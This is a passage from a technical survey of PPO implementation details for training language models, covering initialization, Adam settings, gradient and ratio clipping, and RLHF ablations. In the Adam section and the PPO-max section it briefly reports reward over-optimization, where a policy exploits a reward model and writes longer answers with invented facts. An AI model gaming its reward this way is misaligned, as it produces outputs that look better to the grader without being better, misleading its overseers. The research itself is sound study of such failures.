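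## Initialization, Adam settings, learning-rate annealing and gradient clipping

A critic's initial weights can determine whether a language model trained with PPO learns to reason at length or collapses. In robot control, the policy's initial weights mattered more than the critic's. PPO code also fixed several settings of the optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, but the PPO paper mentions few of them. Some of these settings made no difference in robot control but can considerably change the training of a network with billions of weights.

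### Orthogonal weights and a small policy output

Baselines initializes each layer's weights to an orthogonal matrix, whose rows or columns are perpendicular unit vectors, multiplied by a scale. According to the ICLR Blog Track post that reconstructs the code, the scale is √2 (about 1.41) for hidden layers, 0.01 for the policy's output layer and 1 for the critic's. All biases start at 0.

A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of any vector it multiplies, so signals keep the same size from layer to layer. The factor √2 compensates for ReLU, which halves the average squared signal by zeroing about half of its inputs. Baselines also uses √2 in the tanh networks for robots, where that reasoning doesn't apply.

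The scale of 0.01 makes the first policy almost independent of the observation. In a robot policy whose last hidden layer has 64 tanh units, the mean of each joint torque is the dot product of 64 activations and a weight vector of length 0.01. Each activation lies between −1 and 1, so the activation vector has a length of at most 8. The initial mean is therefore within 0.08 of zero, while the torque's standard deviation starts at 1. With a scale of 1, an activation vector of length 5 would typically put the mean about 0.6 from zero. The robot would then start with random preferences for pushing one way in some postures and the other way in others, and training would have to undo them. In an Atari game, outputs near zero give every action about the same probability.

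Baselines' initialization combines orthogonal weights with a small output scale for the policy, and the small scale probably accounts for most of the benefit. This would explain why the two large control ablations seem to disagree about orthogonal weights. Engstrom and colleagues got higher rewards with Baselines' initialization than with the default one, but in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* most initialization schemes performed alike once the scale of the last layer was a separate choice.

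These scales also assume inputs of moderate size. Atari code divides pixel values by 255, and when the ICLR Blog Track team skipped this step, the KL divergence exploded at the first policy update. They suspected the initialization, and a short calculation supports this. The Atari network uses ReLU and starts with zero biases, so multiplying the inputs by 255 multiplies the outputs by 255. The policy's output layer then behaves as if its scale were 2.55 instead of 0.01.

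### Adam's epsilon

Adam keeps two moving averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ. With hats for the corrected averages and α for the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

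Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not PPO's clipping range. If the gradient stays constant at g, each step has size α|g|/(|g| + ε). The table gives this step size as a fraction of the learning rate α.

| Gradient | ε = 10⁻⁵ (Baselines) | ε = 10⁻⁷ (TensorFlow default) | ε = 10⁻⁸ (PyTorch default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
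| 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

When gradients are much larger than ε, Adam's step size barely depends on the gradients' scale. Below ε, steps shrink in proportion to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent. A large ε thus prevents full-sized steps on tiny, noisy gradients, but it also slows learning for weights whose small gradients contain useful information.

The PPO paper doesn't mention Adam's ε, and the Baselines code offers no option to change it. Its value didn't matter on MuJoCo tasks. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* reports no difference between the values it tested, and Engstrom and colleagues matched Baselines' scores reasonably well with PyTorch's default of 10⁻⁸. This is unsurprising because the networks are small. The policy and critic for Hopper have about 10,000 weights between them. If their combined gradient has a length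 of 0.5 and spreads evenly over the weights, each weight has a gradient of about 0.005, which is 500 times Baselines' ε of 10⁻⁵.

### Decay rates when the data keep changing

Adam's usual decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so it averages the gradient over roughly the last 10 steps and the squared gradient over roughly the last 1,000. This mismatch does little harm if gradients stay a similar size, but in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own training data, and the gradients can change suddenly when it reaches new states.

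Suppose a weight's gradient has been close to zero for thousands of steps and then jumps to a constant g. After k steps at the new value, the size of Adam's step, relative to the learning rate, is

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^k}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}}$$

With the usual decay rates, this ratio is 3.2 at the first step and peaks at about 6.6 after 12 steps, because the numerator adjusts to the new gradient much faster than the denominator. The size of the jump has little effect as long as g is well above ε. With β₂ = 0.95 the peak is 1.1, and when the two decay rates are equal the step cannot exceed the learning rate.

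In *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood (2023) connected this weakness to failures in long training runs. They found that with common settings, agents could learn a MuJoCo task and then get dramatically worse as training continued. In a two-state problem, they traced the collapse to sudden large weight changes from Adam. Setting Adam's two decay rates equal largely prevented it. PPO's clipping gives little protection because it can't undo an oversized step.

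The same β₂ also averages over different amounts of data depending on how many gradient steps the code takes per batch. With 320 steps per batch, as in the original robot experiments, 1,000 steps cover about three batches. With four steps per batch, as in early RLHF, they cover 250 batches, and with one step per batch they cover 1,000, which may be more than an entire run.

### Linear annealing

Baselines lowers the learning rate in a straight line from its initial value α₀ to zero:

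$$\alpha_u = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{u-1}{U}\right)$$

where u is the number of the current batch and U the total. The initial rate is 0.0003 for robots and 0.00025 for Atari. A robot run of a million steps has 488 batches, so the last one trains at about 0.0000006.

Adam's steps hardly shrink when the gradients do, so a constant learning rate keeps the weights moving even when the gradients are mostly noise. Annealing the learning rate reduces this random motion. This is consistent with the control results, where annealing helped most in studies that scored agents at the end of training.

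The drawback is that the schedule depends on the planned length of the run. Halfway through a two-million-step run, the learning rate is half its initial value, whereas an agent trained for one million steps has finished annealing. Comparing the two agents at that point would be misleading, even though they have seen equal amounts of data. A finished run also can't simply continue, because its learning rate has reached zero.

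### One gradient norm for two networks

Before each Adam step, Baselines applies its limit of 0.5 to the policy and critic gradients joined into a single vector:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\|g_\pi\|^2 + \|g_V\|^2}}\right)$$

Gradient clipping is meant to limit the damage from an unusual minibatch. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been steady at 1 and a single minibatch produces 100. Adam's next step is 3.3 times the normal size, and momentum keeps moving the weight in the same direction, for a total extra movement of about 30 normal steps. The large squared gradient also stays in v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, so ordinary gradients then move the weight at about a third of its usual speed, and full recovery takes well over a thousand steps. If clipping cuts the gradient of 100 to 2, the extra movement is about one normal step.

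The clipping threshold matters less with Adam than with plain gradient descent. If every gradient is longer than the limit, clipping rescales them all to the same length, and Adam cancels that common length. The only remaining effect is to give every minibatch equal weight, however large its original gradient. This may be why control studies found little difference between thresholds.

When the policy and critic gradients are clipped together, a large critic gradient also shrinks the policy's gradient. The policy therefore learns less from minibatches with large value errors, even if the two networks share no weights. This could help, because the advantage estimates in those minibatches are less reliable, but it could also suppress learning from surprising rewards. Clipping the two gradients separately would remove this effect. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this problem.

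### Reward and value heads on pretrained models

A language model's output layer is already trained when RLHF begins, so shrinking its weights would be harmful. Reducing GPT-2's output weights by a factor of 100 would give all 50,257 tokens almost the same probability, and the model would write gibberish. The only randomly initialized weights in RLHF are in the new output layers, or heads, that turn a language model into a reward model or a critic.

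Huang and colleagues documented both heads in the code that Ziegler and colleagues released with their 2019 paper. The reward head starts with a bias of 0 and random weights with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d+1}}$$

where d is the length of the vector that the model computes for each token. The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 has d = 1,280, which gives 0.028. If the entries of that vector have a typical size of 1, the initial scores have a standard deviation of about 1. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives the formula without the square root, which Huang and colleagues call a typo. But if that paper's formula refers to the variance, as the notation for a normal distribution usually does, the two descriptions agree.

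The value head's weights start at zero, so the critic initially predicts 0 for every token. This was a sensible first guess for Ziegler and colleagues because they had normalized their reward model to an average score of 0. In their code, the value head sat on the policy network, and the critic's gradient was multiplied by the head's weights before reaching the layers below. With those weights at zero, the critic's error changed only the head at the first step. As the head learned, the error began to change the language model's layers too. Later work avoided this by giving the critic its own network, usually initialized from the reward model.

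### The same epsilon in TensorFlow and PyTorch

Engstrom and colleagues had treated the choice between PyTorch and TensorFlow as neutral. Huang and colleagues found an exception in 2023, when they rebuilt the 2019 RLHF code in PyTorch. Both libraries offer Adam with a setting called epsilon, but PyTorch adds it after correcting v for its start at zero, while TensorFlow adds it before. In terms of the corrected average, the denominators are

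$$\text{PyTorch: } \sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \sqrt{\hat v_t} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With β₂ = 0.999 and the same epsilon setting, the effective epsilon in TensorFlow's Adam is 32 times PyTorch's at the first step, 26 percent larger after 1,000 steps and 3 percent larger after 3,000. The larger epsilon shrinks early updates to weights with small gradients, which acts as an accidental warm-up.

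To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's original program. They then trained on this data with PyTorch's Adam and, separately, with their own PyTorch copy of TensorFlow's Adam. The table compares the policies after the first two epochs.

| Measurement | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
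| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of clipped ratios | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far in KL divergence, and changing the position of ε removed almost all of the difference. The data were identical, so this is unusually clean evidence for the effect of a single line of code.

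The effect later in training depended on the model. With the smallest GPT-2, both versions of Adam performed about equally well. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused larger spikes in reward and in KL divergence from the original model. In one run the KL reached 17.5, although the adaptive controller's target was 6. Huang and colleagues saw this as a sign of over-optimization, in which the policy exploits the reward model instead of improving its answers.

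They concluded that the problem is worse for larger models. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but a rough calculation supports the same conclusion. The calculation assumes that the whole gradient has a norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the weights, and that ε = 10⁻⁵ in both libraries. The last three columns describe the first Adam step.

| Network | Weights | Gradient per weight | PyTorch step (fraction of α) | TensorFlow step (fraction of α) | Ratio |
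|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper policy and critic | 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.000045 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 6.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.000013 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 14 |

These ratios are only illustrative, because real gradients are spread very unevenly across weights. But they show why ε could be irrelevant in robot experiments and important in RLHF. When the same total gradient is divided among many more weights, each weight's gradient is close to ε.

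The calculation also explains why PyTorch versions of PPO could reproduce Baselines' robot scores. The ICLR Blog Track post copied ε = 10⁻⁵ from TensorFlow to PyTorch, so its early steps differ from Baselines'. On a network as small as Hopper's, the difference is only a few percent and almost disappears within ten batches.

### Settings in recent training recipes

Early RLHF code took its optimizer settings from Baselines. The 2019 program annealed the learning rates of both the reward model and the policy to zero. In their later summarization experiments, Huang and colleagues again used a linear learning-rate schedule for PPO and ε = 10⁻⁵, but with AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately.

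More recent recipes look more like language-model pretraining. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used β₂ = 0.95, and GPT-3 and Llama 2 clipped gradients at 1.0. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which trains one model to solve problems and another to invent them, uses the same β₂ and clipping limit.

| Recipe | Schedule | β₂ | ε | Gradient-norm limit |
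|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines, robots | Linear to 0 | 0.999 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| GPT-3, pretraining | Cosine to 10% of the initial rate | 0.95 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, RLHF (2024) | Linear | – | 10⁻⁵ | – |
| *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, reinforcement learning (2026) | Constant | 0.95 | – | 1.0 |

A constant learning rate is convenient when nobody knows in advance how long a run will last, because training can continue as long as the model improves.

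The most direct evidence that Adam's settings matter in this kind of training comes from MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from 2025. Its gradients ranged from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ and were weakly correlated between successive steps. The developers found that common settings such as β₂ = 0.999 with ε = 10⁻⁸ could prevent convergence, so they used β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻¹⁵. For a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹², the change in ε raises the step from 0.01 percent of the learning rate to 99.9 percent. However, they changed β₂ and ε together, and either change could plausibly have helped. A smaller ε lets weights with tiny gradients move, and a lower β₂ lets Adam adapt faster when gradients change.

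Not every language model needs such a small ε. Huang and colleagues trained summarization models successfully with a value ten billion times larger. Either their gradients were much larger or the models could improve while many weights hardly moved. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) reports that such weights can be common. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the square root of v was at most ε for roughly 40 to 71 percent of the entries in a language model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and for 38 to 63 percent of those in its output layer. According to the paper, a small change in overall loss doesn't prove that ε is negligible for every weight.

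The learning rate has changed much more than the other settings. Huang and colleagues used 0.000003 for PPO, a hundredth of the rate Baselines used for robots. They kept this rate for every model size and every stage of training, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate at each stage. Using a single rate made the work easier to reproduce but left some failures unexplained. In two runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence rose to around 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 rated the resulting summaries above human ones less than 20 percent of the time. Without a search, it is unclear whether a lower learning rate would have prevented this.

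*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* tested four learning rates, from 3e-7 to 1e-5, for each of three baseline methods. CISPO, a baseline that caps the probability ratios used to weight its gradient, solved the most problems at 1e-6, while the other two did best at 3e-6. Using the same rate for all three would have put at least one at a disadvantage. The new method used a rate taken from one of the baselines, without a search of its own, so the tuning did not favor it. Adam's decay rates and the clipping limit were kept fixed.

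Even large ablations can leave out the optimizer. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of training reasoning models. After settling how to run generation and training in parallel, they varied six algorithmic choices: the loss, how to average it, advantage normalization, numerical precision, batch composition and the order of the training problems. The six did not include Adam's settings or gradient clipping, so these comparisons can't show how much the optimizer contributed to the winning recipe's performance.

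## PPO's ratio clipping when the policy is a language model

In Engstrom and colleagues' robot experiments, a tuned PPO without ratio clipping came close to full PPO on two of three tasks. The same held for language models in an early RLHF experiment, which made only two gradient steps on each batch of answers. The result is less certain for models trained to reason at length, because their training often makes more updates per batch and sometimes uses answers from older versions of the policy.

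### Turning clipping off in RLHF

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Back to Basics*. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to answer in dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. For Llama-7B on the dialogue task, PPO's reward curves showed no meaningful difference with and without clipping, and if anything, removing it helped slightly. Across all three combinations of model and dataset, clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in an average batch.

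Ahmadian and colleagues argue that large, destructive updates are much rarer in RLHF than in robot control. They say that RLHF stays close to on-policy training, in which the policy learns only from answers it would still give, and that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. After the first token of an answer, their Llama model put about 60 percent of its probability on the most likely token and over 90 percent on the top 16 of the 32,000 in its vocabulary.

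A learning rate of 0.000001 and two gradient steps per batch also kept the updates small. Clipping can't affect the first step, so if the 5 percent figure averages over both steps, clipping could have affected nearly 10 percent of the loss at the second.

The runs without ratio clipping also had no value clipping. Value clipping tended to hurt robot training, so a small gain from removing it could have hidden a small loss from removing ratio clipping.

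Ahmadian and colleagues went on to simplify the algorithm further. Their plain policy gradient drops both clipping and the probability ratio and sets λ to 1. REINFORCE treats the whole answer as a single action, and RLOO adds the leave-one-out baseline. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against reference answers, with these win rates in percent:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
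|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

PPO's 20-point deficit on Llama is unlikely to come from clipping, because the reward curves were so similar. The value of λ is a more likely cause, since reward rose steadily as Ahmadian and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues, however, later found that λ = 1 was the worst of four values for the policy when answers were much longer. PPO's dialogue answers on Llama also averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the plain policy gradient, so this PPO baseline may simply have been poor.

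### Why clipping has no effect on a single gradient step

Suppose the current policy has just generated a batch, so that θ equals θ with the subscript old and every ratio ρ is 1. For small changes in θ, the ratio stays inside the clipping interval, where both terms of PPO's minimum are the same:

$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right) = \rho_t\hat{A}_t \qquad \text{if } |\rho_t - 1| < \epsilon$$

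The gradient at the starting point is therefore

$$\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho_t\,\Big|_{\theta=\theta_{old}} = \hat{A}_t\,\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Big|_{\theta=\theta_{old}} = \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Big|_{\theta=\theta_{old}}$$

On the first step of each batch, PPO's gradient is the plain policy gradient, which doesn't depend on ε. If the code discards the batch after one step, runs with ε = 0.2 and ε = 1,000 make identical updates. With K steps per batch, clipping can affect at most K − 1 of them, which is one of two in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs and 319 of 320 in PPO's original robot experiments.

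The number of updates per batch can depend on the library. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) points out that verl, a library for training language models, splits a batch into minibatches and makes an update on each, whereas TRL follows the original GRPO recipe and uses the whole batch for every update. A recipe that makes one pass over each batch can therefore trigger clipping in verl but never in TRL.

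### More updates, longer answers and older data

Recent reasoning experiments are often far from the single-step case. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 16 updates on each batch, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens.

Small changes also accumulate over long answers. The probability of reaching a certain point in an answer is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens before it. If each token becomes 0.1 percent more likely, the probability of a 53-token summary rises by about 5 percent, but that of a 4,000-token answer becomes about 55 times as large. Ordinary clipping applies to each token's ratio separately, so it would not take effect in either case. *EPIC* (2026) identifies the product of the ratios up to the current token as the exact correction for learning from an older policy's answers,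 and clips that product instead. It reports better reasoning performance than methods with ordinary clipping.

The third change is that the policy being trained may differ from the one that generated the answers. To avoid waiting for the longest answers, some systems stop generation at a token limit and continue later with a newer version of the model. Different parts of one answer then come from different policies, and some ratios can be outside the clipping interval before the first gradient step, so clipping can have an effect even when each batch is used for only one step.

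*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of old data on GRPO, using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training on fresh answers was stable. As the data got older, clipping affected more tokens, the policy's entropy fell faster, and training became unstable despite the clipping, sometimes collapsing suddenly.

### DAPO's higher upper limit

PPO uses the same ε above and below 1. *DAPO* (2025) separates the two limits:

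$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon_{low},\ 1+\epsilon_{high})$$

Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping value to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at the usual 0.2, according to the *DAPO* page in the documentation for Swift, a training library. The change is meant to let the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more quickly.

A symmetric clipping interval affects rare and common tokens differently. An upper limit of 1.2 can affect only tokens whose old probability is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because a more likely token would need a probability above 1 to reach it. For a token that starts at 0.001, the incentive to raise its probability stops at 0.0012. If its probability rose by exactly the permitted factor on every batch, it would need 35 batches to reach 0.5 with a limit of 1.2, and 26 with a limit of 1.28. Real ratios can overshoot the limit, so these figures are only illustrative.

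*DAPO* beat the AIME score of DeepSeek's GRPO run with half as many training steps, but it combined Clip-Higher with three other techniques, so this comparison doesn't show how much the higher limit contributed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trained reasoning models for much longer than usual, adopted the separate limits and reports that they helped preserve entropy.

### Opposite effects on entropy

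Entropy matters here because a model that has become almost certain of every token keeps producing the same solutions and has little left to learn from. Park and colleagues showed that the two clipping limits push entropy in opposite directions. In a simplified model with random rewards, the change in entropy H from one update is approximately proportional to

$$p\,(S_{low} - H)\;-\;q\,(S_{high} - H)$$

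where p is the probability that the policy picks a token whose ratio has fallen below the lower limit, and q is the same for the upper limit. Each S is the average surprise, −log π, of the tokens beyond that limit. Entropy is the average surprise over all tokens, so the two brackets are positive if the affected tokens are rarer than average.

In pretrained language models, the tokens that PPO clips usually have a surprise (negative log probability) above the policy's entropy. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.95 and 50 others have 0.001 each. The entropy is about 0.39, the surprise of each rare token is 6.9, and the common token's ratio can't exceed 1/0.95 = 1.05. Clipping at the upper limit keeps entropy low by stopping rare tokens from gaining more probability, while clipping at the lower limit keeps entropy high by stopping them from losing more.

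The proof requires one dominant token in each state. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78 percent of the states before training and in 92 percent after 360 steps. Park and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with random initial weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over a whole run, whichever limit they removed. An untrained Atari policy also has nearly equal action probabilities, which makes it more like this network than like a pretrained model, so readers of the control literature had little reason to expect the effect.

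The theory assumes separate weights for every state and very small updates, so Park and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-3B with the AdamW optimizer. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and the optimizer's state and ran the second update from each copy, varying only whether they applied the lower clipping limit, the upper limit, both, or neither. Compared with the run without limits, the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 after that single update, the upper limit alone reduced it by 0.0016, and both together reduced it by about 0.0009.

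Symmetric clipping therefore makes a language model more predictable even when the rewards contain no information. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues assigned rewards by coin flip, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Useful rewards reduce entropy further because they teach the model to avoid wrong answers.

The experiment most relevant to whether clipping is necessary trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems, removing one limit at a time. The table shows averages over four math benchmarks and three training runs, with standard deviations.

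| Clipping | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems at least once without changing its average accuracy, so Ahmadian and colleagues' result partly extends to training with 16 updates per batch. But the results also varied more between runs. On MATH500, the largest of the four benchmarks, the standard deviation of the share of problems solved at least once rose from 1.2 points to 11.3 without the upper limit and to 14.4 without the lower one. With three runs, one bad run would be enough to cause this increase, and such a run could itself be a sign of instability. The comparison doesn't include a run with both limits removed.

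### Limits that adjust during training

Xi and colleagues similarly found that raising the upper clipping limit improved performance and slowed the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower limit hurt performance and made entropy collapse sooner. They also found that tokens with negative advantages dominated the updates, partly because the model writes longer answers to problems it fails to solve.

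Balanced policy optimization with adaptive clipping (BAPO) chooses new limits on the ratio for every update. The limits start at 0.6 and 1.2, and BAPO raises them in small steps, to at most 0.9 and 3.0, until tokens with positive advantages contribute at least 40 percent of the loss. Raising the lower limit excludes more of the tokens that the update would make less likely, and raising the upper limit includes more of those it would make more likely.

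On AIME 2024 and 2025, BAPO beat GRPO by 1.6 and 3.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, and by 2.5 and 1.2 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. Each gain is at most one problem out of 30. Xi and colleagues averaged over 16 answers per problem, which reduces noise in testing but not in training. The consistency across models is more persuasive than any single score. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also improved, from 58.4 to 66.0 percent on the MATH benchmark. BAPO also beat GRPO in tests on data of different ages, both with symmetric limits and with Clip-Higher.

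### A quadratic penalty instead of clipping

Çağatan and colleagues removed the limits altogether. Their clipping-free policy optimization (CFPO) applies to language models a penalty that earlier work had tested in simulated environments:

$$\rho_t\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}\left(\rho_t - 1\right)^2$$

For an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope of CFPO's objective with respect to the ratio is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1 and 0 at 1.2. At 1.4 the slope is −1, so the gradient pushes the ratio back down. The clipped objective has a slope of 1 up to a ratio of 1.2 and 0 above that. At the first step on fresh data, the penalty's gradient is zero, so CFPO and clipping again make the same update.

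Çağatan and colleagues compared GRPO and CFPO by training 80 Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on math problems, with up to 16 passes over each batch. Among models without prior instruction tuning, GRPO collapsed at 8 passes with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and at 16 passes with 7 billion. CFPO broke down at 16 passes with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and never with 3 billion. CFPO therefore stayed stable for more passes than GRPO at the two smaller sizes, but apparently not at the largest. Where both methods were stable, they reached similar accuracy on MATH500, but GRPO did better at two of the three sizes on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems.

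Çağatan and colleagues also compared the two objectives in RLHF. They trained Llama3-8B with RLOO's advantages and the default settings of OpenRLHF, another training library, and changed only the objective.

| Test | Before RLHF | Clipping | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
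| IFEval, following exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general capability tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

With clipping, the model learned to write longer answers and lost more of its earlier abilities. The share of clipped tokens also rose during training. The choice of objective made a considerable difference here, so not all RLHF is as close to on-policy as Ahmadian and colleagues' runs were.

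However, the comparison probably favors the penalty. The penalty halves the gradient at a ratio of 1.1, where clipping does nothing, so CFPO moves the policy less at the same learning rate. A model that moves less should keep more of its old abilities. Çağatan and colleagues used settings chosen for the clipped objective and did not tune either version, so clipping with a lower learning rate might have given much the same result.

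### Limits on the whole distribution

Other proposals keep a trust region but measure it differently. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from total variation, a distance between two probability distributions:

$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi_{old}(a \mid s)\right| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{old}}\left[\,|\rho - 1|\,\right]$$

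PPO compares |ρ − 1| with ε only for the token the model sampled, so it estimates an average over the whole vocabulary from a single sample. According to the paper, this estimate is especially poor for language models because most tokens in their vocabulary are very unlikely.

Clipping can block a small change in a token's probability and allow a much larger one. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10, far above the upper limit, but contributes only 0.00045 to the total variation distance between the old and new policies. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75 has a ratio of 0.83, which clipping allows, and contributes 0.075, or 167 times as much.

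*BandPO* (2026) addresses this by calculating a separate clipping interval for each token from its probability and a limit on the divergence between the two policies. All these methods treat ordinary clipping as only an approximation of the trust region. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) still describes clipping as keeping every token's ratio within the clipping range, although Engstrom and colleagues had measured ratios outside that range in robot training.

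### Ten passes for robots and one or two for language models

The number of gradient steps alone doesn't predict whether clipping matters. In Çağatan and colleagues' experiments, splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight minibatches did not cause a collapse by itself, but about eight passes over the same answers made GRPO unstable. This is probably because repeated passes push the same tokens in the same direction each time, whereas each new minibatch contains different answers. Four passes were safe on their own but could end in collapse when combined with more minibatches.

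| Setting | Use of each batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, fresh data | One gradient step | Clipping has no effect |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, RLHF | Two gradient steps | Little difference without clipping |
| Park and colleagues, math | 16 updates | The upper limit reduces entropy; removing it leaves average accuracy about the same |
| Çağatan and colleagues, math | 8 to 16 passes | GRPO collapses despite clipping |
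| PPO's original robot experiments | 10 passes, 320 gradient steps | Training fails without clipping unless the other settings change |

Ten passes worked for robots, but that number is within the range where GRPO with clipping broke down on language models. That many passes may also help language models less, because in Cobbe and colleagues' video-game experiments the extra passes mainly helped the critic. GRPO and RLOO have no critic, so the main reason to reuse a batch with them is to save the compute needed to generate new answers.

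## Ablation studies repeated on language models

Andrychowicz and colleagues could compare more than 50 choices because training small robot agents takes little compute. A comparable run on a language model can take thousands of GPU-hours. Researchers studying which details matter for language models therefore did far fewer runs, and usually changed one choice at a time or added several in a fixed order. They agree that larger batches help, but their results conflict on normalization, the KL penalty and ratio clipping.

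### PPO-max and the signs of collapse

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) tested many of the known PPO implementation details on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model. With plain PPO, the reward model's scores rose and the losses converged, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated.

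Three other measurements revealed the problem. The answers got longer, the KL divergence from the starting model changed sharply, and perplexity fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a low value means the model is nearly certain of every word. Length was a natural warning sign because, in its worst mistakes on Chinese test data, the reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, which often contained invented facts.

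Zheng and colleagues used these signals to compare ways of processing rewards and advantages. Reward scaling, which Engstrom and colleagues had needed for PPO's best robot scores, made no visible difference, probably because a reward model's scores are already moderate in size, while robot returns can run into the thousands. Normalizing the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range delayed the collapse. One tested limit was 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 76 percent of them lie beyond that limit, so most answers earn either +0.3 or −0.3 and the policy gains little from more extreme scores.

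Zheng and colleagues found that only a penalty on KL divergence or an entropy bonus kept training stable for long. They recommended the KL penalty because the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings and had no clear advantage. Pretraining the critic made the early updates steadier, although it hardly mattered whether the critic's weights came from the reward model or the chat model. These experiments used dialogue answers, while the initialization failures that Yuan and colleagues later found involved much longer reasoning.

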